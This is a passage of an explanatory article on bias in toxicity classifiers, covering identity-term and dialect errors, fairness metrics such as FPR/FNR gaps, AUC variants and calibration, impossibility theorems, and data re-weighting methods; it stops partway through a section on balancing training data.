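# Why no single debiasing method for toxicity classifiers improves every fairness metric at once

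## Toxicity classifiers and how they come to err more on some groups

A toxicity classifier is a computer model that labels text as toxic or non-toxic. News sites and social networks use these classifiers to find abuse because they receive far more comments than human moderators could read. Much of the field takes its loose definition of "toxic" from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that builds tools against online abuse. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hate speech, which attacks people for traits such as race, religion or gender, is a narrower category, but many studies use the same data and labels to look for both.

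The best-known classifier is Jigsaw's Perspective API, a free online service launched in 2017 that other programs can query. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that used or studied the service.

A toxicity classifier gives each comment a score between 0 and 1. The website's operator picks a threshold, such as 0.7, and removes comments that score above it or sends them to a human moderator. The choice of threshold can affect groups differently. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested a widely used open classifier, toxic-bert, on a pair of sentences. "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" scored 0.68, and the same sentence with "Muslim" in place of "Christian" scored 0.90. With a threshold of 0.7, a site would flag only the second sentence.

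Jigsaw scaled Perspective's scores against an even mix of toxic and non-toxic text, which hardly any real comment section resembles, so a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that 80% of comments with that score are toxic. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers mostly chose their thresholds study by study and often did not report them.

Any threshold produces two kinds of mistake. Take 1,000 invented comments, 80 of them toxic:

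| | Flagged | Left up |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic (80) | 60 | 20 |
| Non-toxic (920) | 46 | 874 |

The 46 harmless comments that the classifier flagged are false positives, so the false positive rate is 46 out of 920, or 5%. The 20 toxic comments that it missed are false negatives, so the false negative rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%. Because harmless comments are much more common than toxic ones, 43% of the flagged comments are harmless even with a false positive rate of only 5%. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but adds false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse.

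The bias appears as a difference in rates when the same table is drawn separately for comments about different groups, or by their members. A false positive removes a harmless post, such as one by a gay man writing about his own life or by someone answering a racist. A false negative leaves abuse of the group visible. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, call these over-moderation and under-moderation, and cite research in which people who experienced either one trusted the platform less, censored themselves or left.

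### Two kinds of model

An encoder model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, is a neural network that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. To fine-tune it, developers run labelled comments through the network in small batches, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to move the scores closer to the labels. This does not require a huge dataset. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, trained each single-topic classifier on 6,300 to 8,000 comments, in five passes through the data.

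A prompted language model, a general-purpose text generator in the same family as ChatGPT, gets no such training. Instead, the user asks it a question. In their prompt, Wang and colleagues describe toxicity as insults, threats, hate speech or other language likely to offend or harm, then give a sentence and ask for a yes or no. Since the model computes a probability for every possible next word, the probability of "Yes" can serve as the score.

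Encoders and prompted models get their biases from different sources. An encoder learns whatever patterns its labelled comments contain, and a developer can change those comments. A prompted model has associations from its general training, which the person writing the prompt cannot change.

Moderators and researchers use both kinds in 2026. Perspective will stop working on December 31; Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. The most used open alternative is Detoxify, a set of fine-tuned encoders trained on Jigsaw's public data, whose documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities. OpenAI offers a free moderation service with thirteen fixed categories. "Guard models" such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma combine features of both kinds. Developers trained these language models for safety screening, but the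 user still writes the policy into the prompt. Hartmann and colleagues note that this design lets whoever writes the prompt define toxicity. The largest platforms also automate much of their moderation, but outsiders know little about the models they use.

### Identity terms as false evidence

Research on this bias in toxicity classifiers largely starts with *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018). The Jigsaw team reported that early classifiers gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". They traced the problem to the training data, 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. "Gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall.

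Those two numbers are enough to show how the error arises. About 9.6% of the comments in a held-out sample of the same data were toxic. By Bayes' rule, the share of toxic comments among those containing "gay" is then

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58.

The 58% figure is approximate because the inputs are rounded, but it is about six times the overall rate. A model that could use only the presence of the word would make the fewest mistakes by labeling every comment that contains it toxic. Training adjusts a network to make fewer mistakes, so it raises the weight on the word. Other words can outweigh it in a long comment, but a five-word sentence contains little else for the model to use.

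A neural network can, in principle, separate "I am a gay man" from an insult that uses the same word. Dixon and colleagues argued that the network needs enough harmless examples containing the word to be penalised for confusing the two, and the Wikipedia data had too few. Toxic comments in the data also tended to be short, which made the problem worse.

The imbalance also varied in size and direction from word to word, so there was no single bias to remove. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as overall and "Muslim" twice as common, while "black" was only slightly more common, and "bisexual" and "heterosexual" were less common in toxic comments than elsewhere.

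To measure the effect, the team inserted about fifty identity terms into friendly and hateful sentence templates, producing 77,000 test sentences. They then added up the absolute differences between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. The original model's total was 74.13. Balancing the training data with harmless text containing the affected terms reduced the total by only 29%, to 52.94.

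Whether such unevenness does harm depends on how a site uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues imagined a site that reviews every comment before publication, starting with the highest-scoring ones. Comments containing "gay" would then appear sooner, which would be unfair to people writing about something else.

Commercial services still had this problem several years later. In their 2025 audit, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five services from OpenAI, Jigsaw, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and found that the services often relied on group terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services flagged too much harmless content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, including replies that argued against hate. They also missed hate that used coded language without slurs, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people.

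One group can suffer from both false positives and false negatives. This would make sense if the classifier relies on individual words, because a harmless comment containing a word it associates with toxicity would score high, while a hateful comment without such a word would score low. Shifting the threshold for that group would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

### Civil Comments and the Jigsaw sets

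*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced Jigsaw's next dataset, a large collection of real comments, which are messier than template sentences. Most later work on the subject uses this dataset. The comments came from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) describes them as comments made from 2015 to 2017 on independent English-language news sites that used the platform. In the part of the data that paper uses, up to ten people rated most of the comments. The toxicity label is the share of raters who called a comment toxic, and researchers usually treat a comment as toxic if that share is at least half.

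The collection holds about 1.8 million comments. For 450,000 of them, raters also marked which groups the comment mentions, so a comment about "same-sex marriage" counts as mentioning gay people even if it contains no word from a fixed list. Borkan and colleagues found that 8% of all comments were toxic, compared with 13.7% of those mentioning women, 21.3% of those mentioning transgender people and 28.4% of those mentioning homosexuality.

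If the labels behind these percentages are right, comments that mention gay people are abusive more often than others, and a classifier that flags more of them is partly correct. It is biased if it flags the 72% that are harmless more readily than harmless comments about other subjects.

The data has more than one name. Jigsaw released it through a competition on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, as "Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification". Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* lists 1,804,874 training comments, one fewer than the total that Borkan and colleagues report for Civil Comments, plus two test sets of 97,320 each. Papers call this material Civil Comments, Jigsaw, or both. Wang and colleagues report results on "Civil Comments" and "Jigsaw" as two datasets, but their Jigsaw set is the Unintended Bias release. Both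 samples therefore come from the same platform and may share comments, so good results on both are weaker evidence for a method than good results on two unrelated datasets would be.

An earlier Kaggle competition is also called "Jigsaw". It used about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, according to Jigsaw's *Research* page, and toxic-bert was trained on that dataset.

Civil Comments also mentions some groups far less often than others. Raters marked 53,429 comments as mentioning women but only 2,499 as mentioning transgender people and 1,291 as mentioning heterosexual people, even though Jigsaw had used a model to pick out comments likely to mention some identity. With few examples, a network has little chance to learn what harmless talk about a group looks like. A few hundred mistakes on a rare group also add little to the average error that training reduces.

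Scarcity also makes the measurement less reliable. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small encoder, on 160,000 of these comments and tested it on 20,000 more. Of the test comments, 18,217 mentioned no group, 146 were in the group for Black people and 83 were in the group for Jewish people. In a group of 83, a single comment moves the error rate by more than a percentage point. The gap was largest for comments mentioning white people, whose error rate was about four times that of comments mentioning no group. For comments mentioning Christians, the error rate was less than four percentage points above that of comments mentioning no group. Minority status evidently doesn't determine how badly a classifier does on a group, and what people tend to write around the group's name probably matters more.

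### Dialect and the people who label

The discussion so far has assumed that the labels are correct, but for dialect that assumption is doubtful. African American English, a variety spoken by many Black Americans, has its own grammar, in which "She at the library studying" is a complete sentence. An annotator who does not know the dialect may mistake an ordinary remark for a rude or aggressive one and label it toxic. A model trained on those labels learns the mistake. As Ghimire recounts, Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that features of the dialect correlated with toxic labels in several large hate speech datasets.

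Ghimire ran toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the African American English tweets and 0.15 for the others. This is suggestive, but the comparison is rough. Another model had sorted the tweets by dialect, nobody matched the two sets for content, and Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 were harmless. Some of the difference could come from swearing or actual insults.

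Stronger evidence suggests that labels depend on who gives them. One of Jigsaw's own studies found that raters' identity has a statistically significant effect on how they judge comments about identity. Jigsaw did not document who Perspective's annotators were. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that outsiders can measure the over-flagging of dialect but cannot tell whether it comes from the annotators, their instructions or the text they saw.

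Mistaken labels cause a second problem because they usually end up in the test data too. If an annotator has marked a harmless comment in dialect as toxic, a classifier that flags it is scored as correct, and the false positive rate for that dialect looks lower than it is. Adjusting the model to stop flagging the comment won't show up as an improvement.

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested existing debiasing methods on bias linked to identity words and dialect. The methods did little to prevent biased behaviour, and correcting the training labels worked better than debiasing a model trained on the uncorrected ones.

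Researchers now have many more debiasing methods, which re-weight the training data, swap identity words, alter the training procedure or reword the prompt. But Wang and colleagues compared nine of them and found that none improved every fairness metric across race, gender and religion.

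## The fairness metrics and when they can be met together

Wang and colleagues scored each debiasing method on four measures of bias. Three compare how often the classifier errs on comments about different groups, and the fourth measures how much a comment's score changes when the researchers swap its identity words. Other teams check whether toxic comments score higher than harmless ones, or whether a score of 0.8 means the same thing for every group. Some of these measures conflict mathematically, so a debiasing method can't be faulted for failing to satisfy them all, while others only tend to conflict in practice.

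### Gaps between groups

The group scores start from the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR) and accuracy, which is the share of all comments that the classifier labels correctly. To turn one of these rates into a measure of bias, Wang and colleagues calculate it for each group, average the results over the groups, and add up the distances from that average:

gap = Σ |rate for group g − average rate over all groups|

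Suppose the FPR is 4% on comments about Christians, 6% on comments about Jews and 11% on comments about Muslims. The average is 7%, the distances from it are 3, 1 and 4 percentage points, and the FPR gap is their sum, 8 points.

With only two groups, each group's rate is half the difference away from the average, so the sum equals the difference between the two rates. FPRs of 4% and 11% therefore give a gap of 7. Adding a third group at 6% raises the gap to 8, although the lowest and highest rates haven't changed. A three-group sum is always between 1 and 1⅓ times the difference between the lowest and highest rates. Wang and colleagues compare two groups for race (Black and white) and two for gender (female and male), but three for religion, so a religion gap of 8 is not necessarily worse than a gender gap of 7. Dixon and colleagues use a metric that the survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech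 Detection* (2022) lists as the False Positive Equality Difference. Their totals are on yet another scale because they cover about fifty identity terms.

The sum also doesn't show the direction of the bias. If the FPR is 9% for comments about Black people and 4% for comments about white people, the gap is 5 percentage points. A method that swapped the two rates would reverse the bias but leave the gap unchanged. A method that raised the second rate to 9% would bring the gap to zero without helping anyone. Readers would need the rate for each group to detect either outcome, but the results tables of Wang and colleagues give only the gaps and the overall accuracy.

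### Swapping the identity words

Google researchers tested a toxicity classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) built a metric from such pairs. They replace the identity term in a comment with others from a list of fifty and measure how much the score changes each time. The comment's gap is the average size of these changes, and the model's gap is the average gap over all comments.

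The individual unfairness score of Wang and colleagues does almost the same thing, but takes the average at an earlier step:

individual unfairness = |score of the original − average score of the swapped versions|

Suppose a comment about Muslims scores 0.70, its Christian version 0.50 and its Jewish version 0.90. The swapped versions average 0.70, so the individual unfairness is zero, even though each swap moved the score by 0.20. Garg and colleagues' formula would give 0.20. Changes can cancel this way only for religion, because the other attributes have two groups and therefore only one swap.

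Wang and colleagues average the result over the test comments and report it in percentage points. Their ordinary fine-tuned BERT model had a result of 3.17 for race, so exchanging Black and white identity terms moved comments' scores by about three percentage points on average. The metric measures changes in scores, not decisions. A shift from 0.10 to 0.20 counts as much as a shift from 0.45 to 0.55, though with a threshold of 0.5 only the second changes the decision.

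### Ranking and calibration

FPR and FNR gaps depend on the threshold that a website chooses. Borkan and colleagues therefore proposed metrics that need none. They start from the AUC (the area under a curve that plots true positives against false positives), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.0, and guessing gives 0.5. For each group they calculate it three times, with "background" standing for comments that do not mention the group:

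| Metric | Toxic comments from | Non-toxic comments from | A low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | the group | the group | the classifier confuses abuse of the group with harmless talk about it |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | the background | the group | false positives for the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | the group | the background | false negatives for the group |

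An early version of Perspective shows why one AUC is not enough. On template sentences containing the word "homosexual", its subgroup AUC was 0.98 and its BNSP AUC was 1.0, but its BPSN AUC was 0.43. Among sentences with the word, the model was good at separating toxic from harmless. But it scored a harmless sentence with the word above a toxic sentence without it more often than not, so no single threshold could have worked well for sentences with and without the word.

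These metrics replaced an older one, "pinned AUC", which gave misleading results when groups differed in their share of toxic comments. The newer metrics also have a limitation, because they detect only shifts large enough to push harmless comments past toxic ones. In one of Borkan and colleagues' simulations, a group's scores were all somewhat too high. Harmless comments about the group outscored other harmless comments 92% of the time, yet the BPSN AUC was 0.99. The team added the "average equality gap" to catch such cases. It compares the group's harmless comments with other harmless comments, and its toxic comments with other toxic ones. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, where zero is ideal, and was 0.42 in this simulation.

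Researchers who want one number for many groups often combine the AUCs with a power mean, as *HateXplain* (2020), a benchmark for explainable hate speech detection, does:

combined score = ((1/N) × Σ mᵖ)^(1/p)

Here m is each group's AUC and N is the number of groups. A negative power p pulls the result towards the lowest AUC. With p = −5, AUCs of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 combine to 0.71, while their ordinary average is 0.80. The combined score can therefore rise when one group's low AUC improves, even if several other groups' AUCs fall slightly.

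Calibration means that a classifier's scores can serve as probabilities. To measure it, researchers sort a group's comments into bins by score, compare the average score in each bin with the share of comments that are toxic, and average the differences, giving fuller bins more weight. If the 100 comments in a bin have an average score of 0.8 and 60 of them are toxic, that bin's error is 0.20. Surana, using 15 bins, found an error of 0.010 on comments that mention no group and 0.144 on the 83 comments in the Jewish group. Part of that difference is probably an artefact of the small sample. The error can't be negative, so chance variation in small bins pushes it up, even for a perfectly calibrated model.

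### Unequal base rates

The base rate, p, is the share of a group's comments that are toxic. Together with the two error rates it fixes the accuracy:

accuracy = 1 − p × FNR − (1 − p) × FPR

Imagine a classifier that makes both kinds of error equally often for two groups, one of which attracts more abuse:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 10% |
| FPR | 5% | 5% |
| FNR | 40% | 40% |
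| Accuracy | 84.5% | 91.5% |
| Precision | 84% | 57% |

The classifier has the same false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) for both groups, but its accuracy is 7 percentage points lower for group A. Its precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic, is instead lower for group B, where 43% of the comments it flags are harmless.

When two groups have the same error rates, the accuracy gap between them equals the difference in their base rates multiplied by the difference between FNR and FPR, here 20% of 35 points, or 7 points. A method could therefore reduce the accuracy gap by bringing the FNR closer to the FPR, without treating the groups any more alike. This matters for Wang and colleagues' figures because they drew the same number of test comments for each group but did not equalise the share of toxic ones.

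Equal accuracy is also a poor guide to fairness, because two groups can have the same accuracy but different error rates. Take two groups of 1,000 comments, each with 200 toxic ones. For the first group, the FPR is 5% and the FNR is 40%, so the classifier flags 40 harmless comments and misses 80 abusive ones. For the second, the rates are 10% and 20%, so it flags 80 harmless comments and misses 40 abusive ones. Accuracy is 88% in both, but people writing about the second group lose twice as many harmless comments, while the first group sees twice as much abuse.

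Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned BERT with a method called Causal-Debias. The accuracy gap for race fell from 2.05 points to 0.00, but the FNR gap was still 7.98 points, and the FPR gap had grown from 0.50 to 3.90.

### The impossibility theorems

The best-known conflicts between fairness metrics involve precision and calibration. They came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups.

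Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that one fact leads to the other, using an identity that holds for any classifier:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − FNR)

The identity comes from counting correct and wrong flags. If a share p of comments is toxic, the classifier correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of all comments. For each correct flag there are (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones. Dividing the share of comments wrongly flagged by the non-toxic share, 1 − p, gives the FPR. If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, their FPRs and FNRs cannot both match unless the classifier makes no wrong flags or catches no toxic comments. Base rates differed in the COMPAS data, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

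In the example with groups A and B, suppose a developer wanted to raise group B's precision from 57% to group A's 84%. If the classifier still missed 40% of toxic comments in both groups, group B's FPR would have to fall from 5% to 1.3%. Harmless comments about group A would then be flagged almost four times as often as harmless comments about group B.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. Applied to toxicity classifiers, their three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score across groups for toxic comments, and likewise for non-toxic comments. A classifier can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or it predicts perfectly.

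The reason takes only a few lines. Let y be the average score of toxic comments and x the average score of non-toxic ones. In a calibrated group, the average of all scores equals the base rate, so

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, and therefore (1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y).

If x and y are the same in two groups, the second equation implies that p is also the same. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 0 and y = 1.

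In Civil Comments, 13.7% of comments that mention women are toxic, compared with 28.4% of those that mention homosexuality. If a calibrated classifier gave toxic comments an average score of 0.70 in both groups, then by the same equation, harmless comments would average 0.05 in the first group and 0.12 in the second. Better training could bring both averages closer to zero, but they would stay unequal as long as the classifier made mistakes.

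Wang and colleagues measured neither precision nor calibration, however, so these theorems cannot explain why no method improved all four of their metrics.

### Approximate fairness

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) objected that hardly anyone needs exact equality. An FPR difference of 2, 5 or even 10 points may be acceptable, depending on the use. They divided each rate into steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations of FPR, FNR and precision that two groups could both have. Across all pairs of base rates, they found 3,640 combinations when the metrics had to be equal and 199,314 when they could differ by up to 10 points. With a 5-point limit, many combinations remained if the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

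This is consistent with the earlier proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The dispute is over how close the approximation must be, and Bell and colleagues showed that it can be fairly loose. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) uses their work to argue that the theorems overstate the trade-offs developers face.

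This finding is less encouraging for toxicity, where base rates are low. Bell and colleagues found more room to meet the metrics together when two groups had base rates of 40% and 50% than when they had 10% and 20%, although the gap is 10 percentage points in both cases. Their experiments on real data, which covered exams, loans, diabetes and census records, followed this pattern. For a mathematics exam with a base rate of about 31% among both female and male students, they could select a fair group of any size. For a Ukrainian-language exam with base rates of 4.3% and 10.7%, they found no group size that allowed a fair selection.

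In these experiments, an optimiser that knew the true outcomes searched for a set of people that satisfied the fairness conditions. If such a set exists, a model that would select it exists in principle, but training on ordinary data may never find that model.

Suppose a classifier applied to Civil Comments has a precision of 80% and an FNR of 30% for both comments that mention women and those that mention homosexuality. By Chouldechova's identity, the FPRs are 2.8% and 6.9%, respectively. The difference is within a 5-point tolerance, so the classifier counts as approximately fair on all three measures. But a harmless comment that mentions homosexuality is still two and a half times as likely to be flagged. When error rates are this low, a tolerance in percentage points can permit a large relative difference in how often people lose their posts.

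### One threshold for two groups

FPR and FNR gaps often move in opposite directions, for a reason that has nothing to do with base rates. Imagine a classifier whose scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. (These are raw scores, before the model converts them to the range from 0 to 1.) For group A, non-toxic comments average 0 and toxic ones average 2. The classifier adds half a point to everything about group B, so its averages are 0.5 and 2.5. A site that applies one threshold to both groups gets these results:

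| | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| FPR, group A | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| FPR, group B | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| **FPR gap** | **15.0** | **4.4** |
| FNR, group A | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| FNR, group B | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| **FNR gap** | **9.2** | **19.1** |

Raising the threshold cuts the FPR gap by more than two thirds but doubles the FNR gap. The model is unchanged and still adds half a point to the score of every comment about group B.

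Both gaps come from comments that score less than half a point below the threshold when they are about group A but would cross it if they were about group B. With a threshold of 1, most of these comments are harmless, so the bias appears mainly as a difference in false positives, while with a threshold of 2, most are toxic and it appears mainly as a difference in false negatives. The AUC metrics are the same in both columns. With group B as the subgroup, subgroup AUC is 0.92, BPSN AUC is 0.86 and BNSP AUC is 0.96.

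Debiasing can accidentally have the same effect as raising the threshold if retraining lowers the model's toxicity scores overall. The FPR gap may then shrink and the FNR gap grow even if the model relies on identity words as much as before. Anyone who sees one gap improve and the other worsen should check whether the model is simply flagging fewer comments overall.

The trade-off disappears if the site can use a different threshold for each group. With a threshold of 1 for group A and 1.5 for group B, both error rates are 15.9% in both groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed that some adjustment of this kind always exists. Their goal, which they call "equalized odds", is for every group to have the same FPR and FNR. This does not require equal base rates, and they regard that as an advantage over the simpler requirement that a classifier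 flag the same share of every group's comments. Even a perfect classifier would fail that requirement if one group attracted more abuse.

Equalized odds can require more errors on one group, though. Suppose the classifier also separates toxic from harmless posts less well for group B, with average scores of 0.5 and 2.0. If group B's false positive and false negative rates are equal, the lowest they can be is 22.7%, and no threshold brings both down to group A's 15.9%. The site would have to make more errors on group A, for example by reversing a tenth of its decisions on that group at random. Hardt and colleagues accept such randomised decisions and argue that the lost accuracy gives whoever runs the classifier a reason to improve it for the group it serves badly. A moderator might find it hard to explain to a user why a harmless post was removed at random.

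The site would also need to know which group each comment is about when it makes the decision. A loan applicant's file may record the applicant's group, but a comment can mention two groups or refer to one without naming it.

### Word swaps and group gaps

Individual unfairness measures the effect of the identity word itself, for example by swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" in a comment. The group gap between comments about Muslims and comments about Christians also reflects everything else that tends to come with the word, such as the topic, the length of the comment and how openly hostile the abuse is.

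Garg and colleagues point out that a classifier can pass one test and fail the other completely. Suppose two identity terms never occur in the same kinds of sentence. A model could label every real sentence correctly, and so have equal error rates, but mislabel sentences in which one term has been swapped for the other. Another model could give every pair of swapped sentences the same score and still have unequal error rates, because it is right about the contexts in which one group comes up and wrong about the other's.

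The second case is easy to produce. In *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2024) took a simple model that predicts people's occupations from their biographies and set the weights of its gendered words to zero. This removed the swap gap entirely but left a gap between men and women for most occupations.

Group metrics have the opposite weakness, because they measure a difference between groups without identifying its cause. Hardt and colleagues call them "oblivious", meaning that they depend only on the true label, the prediction and the group. Two classifiers could have identical error rates for each group, one because it reacts to the word "gay" and the other because it misclassifies sarcasm that is common in comments about gay people. A method that weakens the effect of identity words would help only the first.

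Swap tests are also flawed because the score should sometimes change. "That's so gay" is an insult in a way that "That's so straight" is not, and a classifier that scored them alike would be worse at protecting gay people. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric. They reasoned that asymmetry is rarer among harmless comments, since a stereotype used to attack one group usually makes little sense when aimed at another, so they reported results for harmless and toxic comments separately. Wang and colleagues removed comments with slurs but averaged over all the remaining toxic and non-toxic comments. Part of their individual unfairness score may therefore penalise a model for correctly scoring two comments differently. Other swaps produce odd sentences. "Christians go to church" needs two changes to become "Jews go to temple", but a program that replaces only the identity term produces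 "Jews go to church".

### No theorem forbids improving all four

A classifier can do well on all four of Wang and colleagues' metrics despite these conflicts. It can have equal FPRs and equal FNRs across groups, and if the FPR and the FNR are also the same number, its accuracy will be equal too, even when base rates differ. For example, a classifier that wrongly flags 15% of harmless comments and misses 15% of toxic ones in every group is 85% accurate in every group. The same classifier could also ignore swapped identity words. These error rates would be an awkward target for moderation, though, because if 8% of comments were toxic, two thirds of the comments flagged would be harmless.

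A classifier can do even better on these metrics while being useless. Hardt and colleagues note that a model that gives the same answer to everything satisfies equalized odds. A model that never flags anything has an FPR of 0% and an FNR of 100% for every group, and swapping words doesn't change its output, so its FPR gap, FNR gap and individual unfairness are all zero. It still has an accuracy gap, equal to the gap in base rates. A model that scores every comment 0.5 and decides by coin toss removes the accuracy gap too, because it is right half the time for every group.

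The coin can also "debias" a working classifier. If it decides a random tenth of the comments, and every score moves a tenth of the way towards 0.5, all three group gaps and the individual unfairness shrink by exactly a tenth for every bias type at once. Accuracy would fall from 88% to about 84%.

No website would want this, but it shows that Wang and colleagues' result is an empirical finding about methods meant to keep the classifier useful, so a better method could overturn it.

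## Re-weighting and balancing the training data

A classifier treats "gay" as a sign of toxicity because the word is correlated with toxic labels in its training data. The most direct remedy is to change the data. Developers can give some comments more weight than others, remove or repeat comments, or add new ones, and then train the model as usual. These methods equalise different things, and some leave the correlation between group and label unchanged.

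### Weights that break the link

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, wanted to train classifiers on records of biased decisions, such as past hiring, without altering the records. They gave each record a weight:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. In their example, five of ten job applicants are women, and six of the ten got the job. If sex made no difference, 30% of the applicants would be women who got the job. Only 20% are, so each of those women gets a weight of 30/20, or 1.5.

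The same formula works for toxicity. Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, report that about 28% of the Civil Comments about Black people are toxic, against about 11% overall. Take 1,000 comments with these rates, and suppose that 100 of them are about Black people:

| | Comments | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| About Black people, toxic | 28 | 0.39 | 11 |
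| About Black people, non-toxic | 72 | 1.24 | 89 |
| Other, toxic | 82 | 1.21 | 99 |
| Other, non-toxic | 818 | 0.98 | 801 |

During training, the algorithm multiplies each comment's error by its weight, so a comment with a weight of 2 has the same effect as two copies of it. In the weighted data, 11% of the comments in each group are toxic, so knowing the group no longer helps predict the label. For training algorithms that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders repeat some records and drop others until the counts match the last column.

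Weighting mistakes on harmless comments about Black people three times as heavily as mistakes on toxic ones should mainly reduce false positives, because the model becomes less likely to flag a comment for the word "black" alone. But toxic comments containing the word will also score lower, so the classifier may miss more of them.

Kamiran and Calders measured discrimination as the difference between two groups' shares of favourable decisions, and did not try to equalise error rates. Eliminating that difference in toxicity classification would mean flagging the same share of every group's comments. If one group really does attract more abuse, the weights remove that pattern from the training data along with the bias.

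### Group balance and group-class balance

Group balance gives each group the same total weight. In the example, every comment about Black people would get a weight of 5 and every other comment a weight of 0.56. Group-class balance gives the same total weight to each of the four combinations of group and label. The three schemes produce quite different training data:

| | Weight on comments about Black people | Toxic share of those comments | Toxic share of other comments |
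|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 10% | 28% | 9% |
| Kamiran and Calders | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| Group balance | 50% | 28% | 9% |
| Group-class balance | 50% | 50% | 50% |

After the groups are balanced, comments about Black people are still three times as likely to be toxic as the rest. Learning this difference now reduces the training loss more, because it affects half of the training weight instead of a tenth. The mutual information between group and label, a standard measure of how much one reveals about the other, is 2.4 times as high as before, so there is no reason to expect a smaller FPR gap. Equal counts may still help with a rare group if the model's mistakes come from having too few examples of how people talk about it.

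Group-class balance breaks the link between group and toxicity, but it makes toxic comments far more common in training than on real websites, which distorts the model's scores. The distortion also differs between groups. Suppose a comment has a 10% chance of being toxic. A model that fitted the balanced data perfectly would score it 0.22 if it was about Black people and 0.53 if it was not.

Wang and colleagues cite Kamiran and Calders for group balance and Dixon and colleagues for group-class balance, but neither source's method exactly matches the name. Kamiran and Calders' weights leave the size of each group unchanged, and Dixon and colleagues added harmless text containing selected words. Wang and colleagues found that group balance doubled BERT's gap in false positive rates for religion, while group-class balance nearly halved it. For race, group balance narrowed the gap and group-class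 balance widened it.

Removing the correlation between dialect and abuse labels from the training data does not always remove it from the model's predictions. Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, trained RoBERTa on tweets in African American English and in "white-aligned" English, discarding tweets until the two dialects had equal counts. In the first version of the data, they left abusive tweets more common in African American English. In the second, they also equalised the label shares. In both versions, the plain model wrongly called African American English tweets abusive about twice as often as white-aligned ones (8.9% against 4.5% in the first, and 10.7% against 4.9% in the second). One possible reason is that discarding tweets does not correct the wrong labels on those that remain.

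Equal label shares did help a second method, adversarial training. An extra network is trained to predict a tweet's dialect from the encoder's internal representation, and the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. With unequal label shares, two versions of this method left the gap in false "abusive" labels at 4.5 and 4.9 points, no better than the original 4.4. With equal shares, they reduced it from 5.8 points to 3.9 and 2.7. However, some of the improvement came from more false positives on white-aligned tweets, and the gains disappeared when Iftimie and Zinn merged the labels into two classes.

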